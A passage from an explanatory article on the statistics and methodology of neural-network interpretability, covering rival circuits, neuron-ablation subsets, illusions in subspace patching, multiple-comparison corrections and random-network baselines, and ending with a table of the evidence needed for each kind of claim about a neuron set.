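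*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in this field, gives a smaller example. As in the redundant pair described earlier, units A and B each copy an input X, and either is enough to produce the output. A circuit containing only A is as small and accurate as one containing only B, so preferring small circuits doesn't help us choose between them.

A different kind of intervention can show which circuit is correct. If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result correctly. Trying more kinds of intervention can therefore separate rival circuits, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which ones will.

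### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 by training a search to avoid connections it had already used. For the object-recipient task, the search found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero, but the two shared only 96 connections. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found that circuits from edge attribution patching changed when only the names in the prompts changed.

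This is strong evidence against calling any one of them *the* circuit, but weaker evidence that the model contains many independent mechanisms. The first and second circuits share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected by chance. More importantly, removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46 per cent. The second circuit can evidently do the task when everything else is silent, but not in a model that lacks the first.

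The few connections that the circuits share also account for much of their accuracy. The researchers reached over 90 per cent accuracy with only 11 connections, all common to several circuits. Three connections, which run through the first MLP and one attention head, gave 86.7 per cent. Removing any one of these three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing all three cut its accuracy to 31 per cent. Chen, Jin and colleagues still reject the idea that these connections form an essential core, because they found good circuits without them when they treated the task's two sentence templates separately.

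### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

Single neurons can give a similar impression. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers didn't.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how many neurons such a change needs. Yavuz tested three models with one to two billion parameters on questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with values from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

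Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

These subsets need not be rival mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, so two separate groups are easy to find. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The results fit this explanation. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data. Whether a group looks replaceable therefore depends partly on the size of the right answer's initial lead.

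### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can also change the answer through a pathway that has no effect in normal runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers use this method to look for concepts spread over several neurons.

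Their simplest example has three neurons. For an input x, their activations are x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is therefore always x, and it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5, along a direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The sum of their activations has to rise from 1 to 5, and patching splits the increase evenly between them. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the whole change in output came from the second neuron, which is inactive in normal use.

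MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. The down projection in Llama 3.1 8B has 10,240 more inputs than outputs, so the activations can vary in at least that many dimensions without changing the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real models for the object-recipient task and factual recall. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them.

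### The reply to Makelov

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They focus on the test Makelov and colleagues use to identify a suspicious direction. The test splits the direction into a part that can affect the layer's output and a part that can't. If patching along the first part alone has a much smaller effect than patching along the whole direction, Makelov and colleagues call the direction illusory.

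In the three-neuron example, the third neuron fails this test even though it does carry the signal. Patching it raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part that can affect the output raises the output to just 1.8. The reply also calls the evidence from real models weak, because patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time.

The first objection seems right, and it matters for neuron circuits because the test would reject a good neuron. But the second neuron contributes nothing in a normal run. Wu and colleagues would regard its potential effect as a real and interesting part of the network's structure, but the patch along the first two neurons is still misleading for someone who wants to know how the model usually gets its answer.

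Patching whole neurons avoids the simplest form of this problem, because each neuron gets a value it takes on a real prompt. In the example, the second neuron would stay at zero. The risk returns when researchers combine values from different prompts or steer neurons beyond their usual range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a case in which adding the average difference between two classes of input flips a decision entirely through a later unit that is inactive on every natural input.

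One precaution is to check whether the patched activations are normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations that are more than 2 units from their usual mean, using a distance that accounts for how the activations normally vary. For a single neuron, this means two standard deviations. That threshold doesn't work for long vectors, because with 100 independent activations the typical distance on normal inputs is about 10. It would be better to base the threshold on the distances seen in normal runs.

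Patching the whole layer is also a useful comparison, because it leaves dormant neurons at their natural values. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that even a direction Makelov and colleagues had presented as sound has a larger effect than patching the whole layer. A larger effect is a warning sign, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a direction is sound, since both patches give an output of 5 in the three-neuron example.

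### The best of half a million scores

Suppose no neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had anything to do with a task, and the 458,752 scores at one token position were noise from a normal distribution. The highest score would still be about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the hundredth highest about 3.5. A significance test at the usual 5 per cent level would pick out nearly 23,000 neurons. The Bonferroni correction allows for the number of tests by dividing the 5 per cent by 458,752, and a neuron would then need a score about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean to pass.

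Computing an attribution score again on the same prompt gives the same result, but a neuron's average score depends on which prompts the researchers happened to use. A neuron might have a high average because it responds to a few names that were common in the sample. Real scores probably also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make large chance results more likely.

The simplest protection against chance findings is to rank neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another. A neuron that ranked high by luck should score close to zero, on average, on the second set.

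### What random networks can pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example using a version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on this network's activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

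To find out how much training adds, the paper proposes applying the same method to B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The formula also applies to random sets of neurons, and gives the one-in-six figure mentioned earlier for the Gemma 4 edits.

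In the trained BERT, classifiers at every layer recognised positive reviews much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random networks. For recognising parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their random counterparts. Much of the necessary information is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so a classifier can succeed even if the model hasn't learned to compute anything relevant.

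Neuron labels may have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained models. The experiment didn't cover individual MLP neurons, but it suggests that a high description score isn't enough to show a neuron has learned a concept.

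A fully random network is a less useful comparison for an agreement circuit. It has no consistent preference for "are" over "is", so calculating faithfulness would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Researchers could instead randomise only a few layers, or shuffle which verb form counts as correct in each training pair. After shuffling, the scores should mostly cancel out when averaged, and the highest remaining ones would show how high a score can get by chance.

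### Why beating random neurons isn't enough

In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 chosen neurons lowered its preference for the right option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random ones barely changed it. The effect held for new wordings and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

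But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. The neurons probably supply something the model needs for any question in this format, and there was no sign that they carry information about a particular capital. A comparison with random neurons couldn't have shown this.

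The evidence a neuron set needs therefore depends on what the researchers claim about it:

| Claim about the set | Main test | Controls and limits |
|---|---|---|
| It influences the answer | Patch or rescale it on held-out prompts | Compare random sets matched for number, layer and activation size; keep activations within their normal range |
| It is necessary | Ablate it alone, then together with possible backups | Use matched random sets and more than one kind of ablation; measure logits as well as probabilities |
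| It is sufficient | Ablate everything outside it | Use matched random sets; check that its neurons behave as they do in the full model |
| It is specific | Ablate it on other tasks, and swap in values from similar questions | If the claim relies on labels, see how well labels score on random-weight models |
| It is the only mechanism | Remove it, repeat the attribution, and search for circuits that overlap with it as little as possible | A failed search rules out only the kinds of rival it could have found |
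| It generalises | Fix the set, then test new wordings, subjects and sentence types | Test matched random sets on the same prompts; rewordings alone don't show that it works on new tasks |
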